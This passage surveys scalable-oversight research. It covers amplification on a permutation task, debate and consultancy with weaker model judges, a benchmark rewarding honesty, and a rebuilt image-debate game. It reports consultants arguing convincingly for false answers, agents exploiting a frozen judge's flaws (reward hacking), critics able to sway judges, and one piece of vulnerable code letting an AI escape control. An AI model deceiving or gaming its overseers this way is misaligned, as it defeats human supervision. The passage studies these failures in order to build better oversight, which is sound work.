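One of the tasks uses a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of 64 items to one of the 64, with no two going to the same place. The question is where an item x ends up after k steps, written σᵏ(x), for k from 2 to 63. H can look up a single step, σ(x), and always gets the right answer. For anything longer, it halves the problem:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

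Here is a small case with eight items:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the question is σ⁵(1). Five steps are two double steps and a single one, so H asks three questions:

| H's question | Source of the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is σ²(1)? | X | 7 |
| What is σ²(7)? | X | 8 |
| What is σ(8)? | Lookup | 3 |

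H returns 3 without having to look at the whole permutation, and X learns to answer σ⁵(1) with 3. Applying σ one step at a time gives the same result: 1, 4, 7, 2, 8, 3.

An untrained X can't answer σ²(1), but H can find it with two lookups. X therefore first learns to take two or three steps, because H can do those without help. That lets H and X together handle four to seven steps, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

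Mistakes can spread in the same way. If X answers σ²(7) with 5 instead of 8, H looks up σ(5), returns 1, and X learns a wrong answer. Suppose X were right on 99% of the two- and three-step questions and copied its later training answers perfectly. Each new answer needs two right answers from the stage before, so X would be right about 98% of the time on four to seven steps, but only about 85% of the time on 32 to 63. Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly between stages, but X still learned the task.

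### How much work the expert saves

In the other four tasks, the network has to find the value of a variable defined by a chain of assignments, the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern, the distance between two points in a graph, or the label of the tree that contains a given point. Christiano and colleagues also trained the network on the true answers for comparison. Amplification solved all five tasks, but it took modestly more training steps than training on the true answers and about twice as much computation per question.

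The expert's workload differed far more. Training on the true answers required tens of millions of labelled examples. Amplification called on H 6,000 times for the chain of assignments, 7,000 times for the permutation task and 24,000 times for distances in a network. X still needed a lot of training, but H′ rather than H supplied the answers. The method therefore saves the expert's time but uses somewhat more computation.

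Christiano and colleagues list four simplifications:

- A program splits the questions, so the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real questions, or whether a network could learn to imitate them.
- Correct answers are easy to compute, whereas the method is meant for tasks where nobody can produce them.
- X learns by copying answers. In many important applications it would probably learn by maximising a reward instead.
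- The training questions already cover every subquestion that H might ask. In a realistic setting, the designer would have to make sure of this.

The program also leaves out most of what makes human supervision unreliable. H never makes a mistake of its own, and nobody tries to persuade it of anything. H does make some checks. In the network task, for example, it answers with a question mark if X names a first stop that isn't connected to the starting point. But X gains nothing by getting a wrong answer past H, so these experiments can't reveal reward hacking. They do show that training can be stable when the learner helps produce its own training answers and has no outside measure of success.

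### Nine tasks and four judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Google DeepMind, 2024) used language models as judges and compared hidden evidence with differences in ability. It tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks, each with 128 two-answer questions. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. These models are now far behind the best available, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful.

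In three of the nine tasks, the judge cannot see the source text, which is a story, a Wikipedia article, or an expert's explanation of a graduate-level science question. The debaters can quote the text, and a program marks whether each quotation appears in it. Five other tasks, with nothing hidden from the judge, cover exam questions from many subjects, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, and the same science questions without the expert's explanation. The ninth task uses images, which the judge can also see.

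Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all three kinds of task, although the researchers themselves call consultancy with randomly assigned answers a weak baseline. The comparison with a judge who answered alone was less favourable:

| Judge | Debate compared with judge alone, source text hidden | Debate compared with judge alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
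| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the image task, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, the judge did not perform significantly differently with debate than unaided (p = 0.11). If debate had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 11% of the time.

The right-hand column is the test of a capability gap, but only two of its rows are informative. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged copies of itself, so there was no gap, and the researchers think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. Of the other two rows, one shows a small gain and the other shows a result that could be chance.

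Every judge did better with the source text than with a debate. The hidden-text tasks are therefore information gaps in the sense above, and debate restores part of the hidden information. The paper also notes that in Khan and colleagues' earlier study, the verified quotations seemed to help the judge more than the arguments did. A person supervising an advanced AI can't count on having a program to verify its claims.

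A capability gap raises a different problem, because a weaker judge may not recognise a good argument. The researchers read twelve formal-logic debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5 had given the wrong verdict. Eleven of the verdicts were wrong because the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. Telling the judge to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no significant difference to its accuracy or lowered it.

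In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call an information gap a poor proxy for a capability gap, and they ran a test that hid no information from the judges. They collected 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers to a hard multiple-choice question and exactly one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, scored between 11% and 26% on their own and averaged 49.2% after a debate.

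This large apparent improvement could come partly from the debate narrowing the choice to two answers, one of which is right, because a judge could then score 50% by tossing a coin. Judges did better (57.0%) when the two models argued without replying to each other.

The protocol Jiang and colleagues propose lets the models look for the source of their disagreement and change their minds, and it scored 62.1%. But the models ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, almost always accepted the answer they agreed on. This may be a good way to get answers out of two honest models, but it leaves the judge little to do. Always siding with the better model of each pair would have scored 64.6%, although a judge would not know in advance which model that was.

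### A critic for a judge who can see everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) reports more encouraging results with a different form of debate. A *proposer* writes a solution to a problem, and a *critic* reads it and decides whether to agree or disagree. The two then exchange two rounds of speeches. The judge sees the problem, the solution and all the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. The consultancy version leaves out the critic.

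The tasks are 976 programming-contest problems, marked by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and draw the next grid exactly. In June the researchers added competition mathematics in a post on the forum LessWrong, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

They score the judge by *macro-F1* rather than accuracy, because a judge that approves everything has high accuracy when most solutions are correct. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. Each is high only if the judge recognises most solutions of that kind and is usually right when it assigns that label. In one of the puzzle experiments, a judge that approved every solution would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because it would never catch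 a wrong one.

Elasky and colleagues report these scores for eight pairings of strong model and judge:

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution alone | Solution and defence (consultancy) | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
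| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Comparing full debate with consultancy, they count five of the eight as successes for debate: both logic pairings, the larger Qwen pairing on code and mathematics, and gpt-oss on mathematics. In mathematics, consultancy is a weak baseline, because every judge did worse after hearing the proposer defend its solution than after seeing the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 with just the solution and 0.746 with a debate, so its gain over consultancy came only from avoiding the harm that consultancy did. In the other four cases,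 debate also beat the solution alone, though only slightly in mathematics.

The last two columns show that the speeches after the critic's first statement added little. In the three successful code and logic pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94–99% of cases. One independent critique provides nearly all the benefit and takes less computation. These experiments give little support to the complexity argument for debate, which depends on further rounds extending what a judge can settle. They aren't strong evidence against it either, since a single counterexample is often enough to refute a faulty program or a wrong grid.

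### When the critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that debate works only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Being better at solving the problems is not enough. On the code problems, Qwen3.5-122B solves 73.7% by itself and its judge 65.2%, while gpt-oss solves 67.7% and its judge 59.0%. The gaps are almost the same, at 8.5 and 8.7 points, but debate helped the Qwen judge a great deal and the gpt-oss judge hardly at all. The Qwen critic was much better than its judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, whereas the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge.

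The researchers then replaced the 35B judge in the successful Qwen code debates with the larger model that had played the debaters. The score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 with consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 with debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 0.140 to 0.033 because the new judge needed less help.

Changing the judge's instructions had a similar effect. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself. With a simpler prompt, the 35B judge scored 0.774 with consultancy, and the benefit of debate was 0.073, about half the original figure. The original prompt had been making this judge worse when it heard only one side. But the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because that judge began to produce badly formatted verdicts. A model's weakness as a judge can therefore depend on its instructions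 as well as its size.

The judge must also check what the critic says. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict. In the three successful code and logic pairings, the judge had worked through the solution itself in at least 78% of them. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised the critic's statement instead of testing it.

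Even the better judges may depend heavily on the critic. Elasky and colleagues report that the recall of the Qwen3.5-35B judge, meaning the share of solutions it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably errs on harder problems, which would explain part of the drop. But the researchers suspect that the judge often just accepts the critic's view. If so, the debate score mainly measures how good the critic is. A critic trained to mislead such a judge would have a lot of influence over its verdicts, and nobody had trained these critics to do that.

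A commenter on the post objected that this isn't adversarial debate, because the critic is free to agree, and called it a "scaffolded grader". The researchers accepted that it isn't adversarial. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours whichever format leads to more balanced verdicts, so the researchers recalculated the results with Youden's J, which is zero for a judge who guesses at random. All five gains remained significant. The gains in plain accuracy are smaller, at about 11 percentage points in logic, 7.6 in code, and 2.5 and 5.0 in mathematics.

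The evidence for the condition about the critic comes from only a few pairings, all with a judge from the same model family as the debaters. Related models may share blind spots, so a judge from another family might catch more of the debaters' errors or have more trouble following their arguments.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

Most of these studies measure how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this can be misleading. They imagine a protocol in which the strong system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. If the strong system is usually right, the judge will be too, even though there is no oversight. In the DeepMind experiments, for instance, such a judge would have scored 88% on the hidden-text questions, 84% on the questions with nothing hidden and 71% on the image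 questions, because that is how often the strong model's own choice was correct.

Their alternative is the *agent score difference*, which measures how much better off the strong system is when it argues for the truth. The experimenter runs the protocol twice, once with the system arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Then

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

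where p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system has argued for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from different runs. A judge who believes everything gives both a probability of 1, so the score is zero and the system has no reason to be honest.

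In practice, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a version based on squared errors, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Their formula simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), which runs from −2 to 2. They tested it on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the strong systems also had a calculator, which the judge lacked. Giving a tool only to the strong system is another way to create a gap, and the tool could also be web search or code execution.

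| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate scored highest, but only slightly. The judge's score before it heard any argument corresponds to an average probability of about 0.81 for the true answer. The best debate raised that to about 0.86. The test used only 100 easy questions, so this is weak evidence that debate helps.

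The low score for consultancy is more striking. The consultant was prompted to treat convincing the judge as its only goal, and it was nearly as convincing when it argued for the false answer as for the true one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute the low score to the conversation between judge and consultant, since a single argument without conversation did far better. However, the single arguments came from a differently worded prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

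The measure relies on prompting a model to act honestly or dishonestly, and assumes that a system that is dishonest without being prompted would behave in much the same way. It is also an average, so a protocol could score well and still fail badly on a few questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores as well, because one piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could be enough for an AI to escape control.

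### Picking a gap and checking that it exists

The right replacement for the human depends on the question:

| Supervisor | Suitable question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A program that splits questions | Is a training process stable, and how much expert work does it need? | Human error and persuasion |
| A judge with some evidence hidden | Does the protocol bring the relevant evidence to light? | Arguments that the judge couldn't follow even with all the evidence |
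| A smaller model with all the evidence | Can a judge make use of a more capable system's arguments? | The particular weaknesses of people, and a gap of known size |

Hidden evidence lets the experimenter set the exact size of the gap, for instance by revealing four pixels or six. It is a sensible first test because a protocol that can't get facts to an uninformed judge is unlikely to do better with harder problems. But an experiment needs a capability gap to support the claim that a method will help people supervise systems smarter than themselves. The graduate-level science questions in the DeepMind study are a useful model because, using the same dataset, experimenters can hide an expert's explanation from only the judge or from everyone.

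A smaller model is not always a weaker judge of the questions it is given. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the debater was Claude Opus 4.5, and the model judges ranked below it on public leaderboards. Before the debate, each judge chose between two possible answers to each question. The models were right 79.6% of the time, so a debate could correct them on only about one question in five. The human judges were right 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Carro and colleagues did not report how often the debater could answer correctly on its own, so the gap in accuracy between it and the judges is unknown.

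Several checks are worth making before running a protocol:

1. **Test the judge alone, with the same choices it will have later.** If the debate will narrow ten options to two, the judge's score on ten options is the wrong starting point.
2. **Test the strong system on the same questions.** If it will act as a critic, test how well it classifies solutions, not just how well it solves problems.
3. **Give the judge everything the strong system has.** If the judge then does well, the gap is one of information.
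4. **Try a second prompt and a stronger judge.** If a change of wording removes most of the benefit, the prompt was causing much of the weakness. A stronger judge should need less help.
5. **Check a sample of the ground truth by hand.** The appendix to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports flaws in 646 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular programming benchmark. In an earlier experiment on it, judges appeared to approve 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, against 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced this to unclear instructions and faulty tests, which had marked some good programs as wrong.

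These checks need repeating whenever the models change. Elasky and colleagues dropped four datasets, including the original ARC-AGI puzzles, because their models already solved nearly every problem that had a reliable answer.

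## Choosing baselines, judge training and agent strength: the pixel task rebuilt in 2026

A rebuild of the 2018 pixel task, posted on LessWrong in 2026, added the comparison with consultancy that the original lacked. Some of its judges were trained on evidence that agents had chosen, and its agents varied in how hard they searched for evidence that would sway the judge.

### The rebuilt game

The rebuild divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four of them. Each choice of four cells is called a *mask*, and there are 58,905 possible masks. The judge is a small convolutional network trained to classify images from random masks, much as the 2018 judge was trained on random pixels. A second network is trained on full images, and its accuracy serves as the ceiling. On MNIST, the judge scores 60.6% with one random mask, compared with 99.2% for the full-image classifier.

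One agent, here called the *proposer*, names a class, such as "5". In consultancy, the proposer also picks all four cells to reveal. In debate, an *opponent* picks two of them. In the two-turn version, the proposer reveals two cells and then the opponent reveals two. In the four-turn version, they alternate, revealing one cell at a time.

Nobody tells the proposer to be honest or to lie. It names whichever class will end up with the highest score from the judge. If p(c | m) is the probability that the judge gives class c on seeing mask m, the consultant looks for

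max_c max_m p(c | m)

and the proposer in a two-turn debate looks for

max_c max_a min_b p(c | a, b)

where a is the proposer's pair of cells and b is the opponent's. These have the same shape as the "there is an x" and "there is an x such that for every y" formulas behind the theoretical case for debate.

There were so few masks that the researchers could run a frozen judge on every one and compute perfect play. The 2018 players had to use a tree search, which sometimes missed the best move.

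The images come from MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Each dataset also has a *whitened* version, in which every class has the same average image and no correlations between pixels. On these versions, a classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values scores 10%, which is chance, so the judge must find subtler patterns. The whitening uses each image's label, even for test images, which may leave a trace of the label in the image. The full-image classifier does better on whitened FashionMNIST (97.0%) than on the original (90.5%), so the whitened datasets aren't simply harder versions of the same task.

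### The agent's answer and the judge's answer

The rebuild reports both selection accuracy, based on the class the proposer commits to, and judge accuracy, based on the judge's own top class.

The researchers treat selection accuracy as the main score because, after training, a user would take the agent's answer and might never run a debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* uses judge accuracy instead. One of its researchers explained in the paper's forum discussion that the team wanted to know what kind of feedback a consultant would receive in training.

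The two scores are identical in consultancy at full strength, though they can differ a great deal in debate. A full-strength consultant finds the highest probability the judge gives to any class on any mask, and that class must also be the judge's top choice on that mask.

### Quantilizers: a dial for optimisation

An agent that searches every mask for the one that best supports its claim puts heavy pressure on the judge. To vary the pressure, the researchers used *quantilizers*, which Taylor described in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks the actions by value and draws one at random from the top fraction q. When q is 1, it follows the base distribution. As q shrinks, it gets closer to always taking the highest-ranked action.

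A quantilizer limits the damage because it can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as high. If one mask in 1,000 misleads the judge, a random choice misleads it 0.1% of the time, and a draw from the top tenth does so at most 1% of the time. Always taking the top mask could mislead it every time.

In the rebuild, the base distribution is a uniformly random choice of cells, and the dial is a number of options k instead of a fraction. The consultant names the class with the highest average probability over that class's k best masks, then shows the judge one of those masks at random. Here is an invented case with an image of a 5 and only five masks:

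| Judge's probability | Mask 1 | Mask 2 | Mask 3 | Mask 4 | Mask 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For 5 (true) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| For 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

At full strength (k = 1), the consultant compares 0.80 for the 5 with 0.90 for the 6 and claims a 6. With k = 2, the averages are 0.775 for the 5 and 0.575 for the 6, so it claims a 5. With k = 5, they are 0.59 and 0.32, and it still claims a 5.

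The judge sees only the mask. It is never right when k = 1, always right when k = 2, and right four times out of five when k = 5. A moderately strong consultant therefore helps this judge most, even though the consultant's own answer is just as good when it picks evidence at random.

In debate, each player ranks its available moves and picks at random among the k best. The researchers randomized only this choice of evidence and not the choice of class, because a proposer that sometimes claimed a random digit would score near chance for uninteresting reasons.

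"Zero-capability", the rebuild's name for the agent at the random end of the dial, is misleading. This agent has the judge's average probability for each class across all 58,905 masks and names the class with the highest average. It works like an ensemble, which averages many weak predictions into a better one. The agents also predict each other's randomised play perfectly, so turning the dial down doesn't make them much like people.

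### Results against a frozen judge

In these experiments, the opponent names no class and simply tries to lower the judge's score for the proposer's claim. The last three columns give selection accuracy with agents at full strength, in per cent:

| Dataset | Full image | Judge, one random mask | Judge, average over all masks | Consultancy | Two-turn debate | Four-turn debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
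| MNIST | 99.2 | 60.6 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 99.7 | 58.0 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.5 | 66.7 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.5 | 79.6 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 97.0 | 55.6 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.3 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.9 | 39.3 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 69.6 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 40.3 |

When agents pick cells at random, both protocols start at the averaged judge's accuracy. As the consultant grows stronger, its selection accuracy falls on all six datasets. The drop is 3.1 points on MNIST and is largest on whitened MNIST, at 22.8 points. On whitened FashionMNIST, the full-strength consultant's accuracy is lower than the judge's with four random cells. Debate accuracy changes little, ending between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above where it started.

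The consultant's decline is a small-scale example of reward hacking. The 58,905 possible masks often include one that makes the judge very confident of a wrong class, and a stronger consultant is more likely to find it. In a debate, the proposer picks only two of the four cells, and the opponent picks the other two to counter their effect.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found a related contrast with language models in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Judges answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win, but they found no such benefit from training consultants to persuade.

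On five of the six datasets, judge accuracy rises as the consultant gets better at choosing evidence, then falls once the consultant starts to exploit the judge. The peak comes 78–95% of the way to full strength. On whitened MNIST, for instance, accuracy reaches 79.5% and then drops to 72.0%. On ordinary MNIST, the sixth dataset, it keeps rising up to full strength.

That exception matters for the 2018 result. On ordinary MNIST, the rebuilt four-turn debate raises judge accuracy from 60.6% to 89.9%, about as large a gain as in 2018, but a full-strength consultant with no opponent raises it to 90.4%. A large improvement over random evidence therefore doesn't require an opponent, though the games differ in too many ways to say what consultancy would have scored in 2018. On the other five datasets, full-strength debate gives higher judge accuracy than full-strength consultancy.

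The researchers also made one player stronger than the other. A stronger opponent generally made the proposer's claim slightly more accurate but lowered the judge's accuracy, while a stronger proposer raised the judge's accuracy. Measuring only one of the two scores could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a stronger opponent helps.

### Which baseline debate has to beat

Debate beats full-strength consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points of selection accuracy. When each protocol runs at its best strength, with both debaters equally strong, debate's lead shrinks to between 0.4 and 2.9 points. Consultancy does best when the consultant plays at or near random, so this second comparison is nearly one between debate and the averaged judge. Debate's largest lead over the averaged judge is 2.9 points, on whitened FashionMNIST.

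On that dataset, the performance gap recovered by debate varies fourfold with the choice of floor. Debate's best score, 75.4%, recovers 0.48 of the gap to the full-image classifier if the floor is the judge with one random mask, but 0.12 if the floor is the averaged judge. Averaging also takes little compute. In a later run on CIFAR-10, the average over 144 random masks scored 45.8%, against 46.1% for all 58,905 masks.

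As another reference point for how much improvement is possible, the researchers had a helper pick, for each image, the mask that made the judge most confident in the full-image classifier's answer. The judge then scored 99.2% on MNIST and came within 2.3 points of the full-image classifier on every dataset. So four cells are enough for a frozen judge if a reliable helper picks them. But the result also reflects how easy the judge is to steer, because a judge that could be led to any answer would also do well on this test.

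The researchers advise checking whether the best strategy in consultancy is deceptive before comparing consultancy with debate. If an agent earns the most by being honest, an opponent has little to correct. On ordinary MNIST, the full-strength consultant is right 90.4% of the time, so this dataset is poor for testing whether debate prevents deception, and whitened FashionMNIST is much better.

### Is the opponent only a regulariser?

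The researchers conclude that with a frozen judge, debate acts mostly as a *regulariser*, a restraint on optimisation. In their account, the opponent keeps the proposer away from the rare masks that fool the judge but contributes little else. Randomising the consultant's choices has much the same effect.

The flat debate curves fit this account well, but this kind of restraint can still be useful. An experimenter needs labels to find the agent strength at which consultancy peaks, and nobody would have labels for the questions debate is meant to answer. Debate gives nearly the same selection accuracy at any strength, so the strength doesn't need to be tuned.

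The obvious alternative to debate is to drop the opponent and average the judge's predictions over random evidence. This works here because the class the judge rates highest across random cells is usually the true one. The researchers point out that it would fail on many real questions. Random lines from a book rarely answer a specific question about it, and people who read them might agree on the wrong answer. On such a task, keeping the agent close to random evidence would not help, and debate would have to be accurate for some other reason.

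The frozen-judge results can't settle whether it could, because the theoretical case for debate assumes a judge who is limited only by computing power and knows that one side picked the evidence to persuade and the other to refute. The frozen judge treats every mask as a random draw. To test the theory more fairly, the researchers trained judges on debates.

### Training the judge on chosen evidence

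At each training step, the agents find their best play against the current judge on a training image. The judge receives the result and adjusts its weights slightly towards predicting the true label. Only the judge learns, since the agents have no weights, and the researchers saw no instability.

Searching every possible game at each step would take too long, so every protocol gets 1,296 judge evaluations per image. The consultant tries 1,296 random masks. In a two-turn debate, the proposer tries 36 pairs of cells against 36 replies each. In a four-turn debate, players consider six cells at each turn, which also gives 1,296 evaluations (6⁴).

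In one set of runs, the judge sees only the cells, as in 2018. In another, it also sees the class the proposer named, and the opponent's class if there is one. The second setup is closer to the intended use of debate, where a person would normally know which answer the agent was defending.

The task remains nontrivial even though the judge sees the claim. If the judge accepted every claim, the proposer could name any class and get the same high score. In training, though, each false claim the judge accepts increases its loss, so it learns to give lower scores to claims that the cells contradict. The judge will still accept some false claims, because four cells can't expose all of them.

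The researchers also tried three scoring rules for the opponent:

- **Critic only.** The opponent names no class and tries to minimise the judge's score for the proposer's class. It never has to defend an alternative, so criticism is cheap and may leave the judge with too little confidence in good answers.
- **Rival named early.** The opponent names a class right after the proposer does, before either reveals a cell. The proposer's payoff is the judge's score for its own class minus the score for the opponent's.
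- **Rival named last.** The payoff is the same, but the opponent names its class after all four cells are visible.

These are the results in per cent. The claim-visible columns show judge accuracy, and selection accuracy is within about 0.1 points of it throughout.

| Protocol | MNIST, claim hidden: judge accuracy | MNIST, claim hidden: selection accuracy | MNIST, claim visible | Whitened FashionMNIST, claim visible |
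|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8 | 95.8 | 94.4 | 75.5 |
| Two turns, critic only | 92.3 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 75.3 |
| Two turns, rival named early | 58.4 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 76.1 |
| Two turns, rival named last | 87.8 | 88.1 | 94.1 | 75.4 |
| Four turns, critic only | 85.2 | 86.8 | 88.9 | 65.5 |
| Four turns, rival named early | 58.6 | 88.6 | 88.3 | 67.5 |
| Four turns, rival named last | 81.4 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 66.8 |

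When the judge can see the claim, two-turn debate and consultancy work about equally well. The judge almost always adopts the proposer's claim, but most claims are true because the judge's occasional refusals make lying a poor strategy.

Training helps consultancy most. On whitened FashionMNIST, the consultant's accuracy is 50.6% with the frozen judge and 75.5% with the trained one. Part of that difference may come from the weaker search, since the consultant now tries only 1,296 of the 58,905 possible masks, or 2.2%. But more searching no longer seems to lower accuracy. In separate runs on the same dataset, each with a judge trained against that amount of search, accuracy was 73.6% when the consultant tried 324 masks and 76.6% when it tried 1,296. The researchers don't report how a trained judge performs against a consultant that searches every mask, which would be a stronger test of whether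 training has removed the judge's weaknesses.

Four-turn debate does clearly worse than two-turn debate, and the researchers have no firm explanation. One possible cause is the sampled search, because a player who considers only six of the available cells each turn may often miss the good ones. Against the frozen judge, where the search was exact, two and four turns gave almost identical selection accuracy on every dataset.

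### Whether the judge used the opposition

To test whether judges benefit from knowing that the agents are opponents, the researchers trained control judges that saw the chosen cells but not which agent had revealed each one. With the claim hidden and a critic-only opponent, knowing who revealed each cell raised judge accuracy by 5.3 points in two-turn debates and 11.5 in four-turn debates. With the claim visible, the accuracy of judges and controls on MNIST differed by at most about a point.

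A judge that isn't given the claim may use the proposer's cells to infer it. When the judge is given the claim, information about who revealed which cell is less useful. The comparison is imperfect because the judges given the claim were also smaller networks, but it suggests that the judges made little use of the opposition itself.

The theoretical argument requires a judge that can reason, in effect, "if this claim were false, a strong opponent would have shown me something better than that". A network with two convolutional layers may not be able to learn such a rule. The null result could therefore mean either that the judge had nothing to gain from the opposition or that it was too simple to gain from it.

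The small number of cells also puts debate at a disadvantage. The opponent chooses half of them to make the judge doubt the claim, so the judge sees at most two cells chosen to support it. The researchers suggest giving the proposer three cells and the opponent one. They defend keeping the total equal, though, because a protocol that needs more evidence to reach the same accuracy is not much of an improvement.

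Lack of headroom explains some of the MNIST result, because consultancy is already within five points of the ceiling. It doesn't explain the result on whitened FashionMNIST, where consultancy is more than 20 points below the ceiling and the best debate rule gains less than one point. On CIFAR-10, with the same number of masks searched, selection accuracy was 46.0% for two-turn debate and 44.9% for consultancy, a difference the researchers estimate is not statistically significant.

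Perhaps debate needs arguments as well as evidence. The researchers tested a minimal version of this idea by letting the agents attach a 0 or 1 to each cell they revealed. The symbols had no meaning at the start and could gain one only through training. Accuracy in debate hardly changed. On whitened FashionMNIST, two-turn judges scored 71.9% with the symbols and 71.7% without. The proposer mostly used its symbols to repeat its claim, which the judge could already see.

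The researchers suspect that pixel tasks are poorly suited to showing a benefit from arguments. A judge with unlimited computing power and only four cells could work out every possible argument about those cells. Arguments save computation, so they should matter most to a judge that has all the evidence but can't process it. The image results are therefore good evidence for the regulariser account of this game, but they provide little evidence about debate over problems that are hard to think through.

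### The dispute over training the judge

Irving and colleagues kept their judge frozen so that the game would not depend on the true label. The researchers who rebuilt the task argue that, with a frozen judge, debate may win only because a consultant can exploit the judge's flaws. Such a win would not be evidence that opposition lets a judge settle harder questions.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the 2018 judge also learned from labelled digits. It learned from random pixels, while the rebuild's judges learn from cells that agents have chosen. In both experiments, the judge gets no labels at test time. The rebuild's agents never learn from the labels directly and respond only to the judge's scores.

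The rebuild assumes a supply of questions that have known answers and resemble the questions that matter. People could get some practice on such questions, and Irving and colleagues list teaching people to judge better as a possible remedy for biased judges. But training could not remove every exploitable error from a person's judgement. The rebuild's researchers accept that their trained judges don't represent a realistic protocol, since real oversight depends on human judgement.

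Using a frozen judge tests how strong agents affect a supervisor with fixed flaws. In that setting, having an opponent clearly helped against a full-strength agent. Training the judge tests whether the protocol still has an advantage once practice has removed many of those flaws, and for these images it had almost none. Human judges probably fall somewhere in between, so it makes sense to run both versions.

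### When both agents choose the same answer

Two of the rebuild's designs failed in ways that could easily recur with language models. In the first, the opponent names a rival class early. Suppose the proposer claims a 7, and the judge is likely to give the 7 a probability of 0.8 and the 9 only 0.1. An opponent who names the 9 loses by 0.7, but one who also names the 7 gets a payoff of zero, whatever cells either player reveals. Neither player then has any reason to show the judge anything useful.

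In the runs with the claim hidden, selection accuracy remained at 93.8% in two-turn debates, while judge accuracy fell to 58.4%. The threat of a rival still made the proposer choose well, but the evidence was slightly less useful to the judge than random cells. When the judge could read the claims, its accuracy rose to 94.0%, so that score alone would not have revealed the problem.

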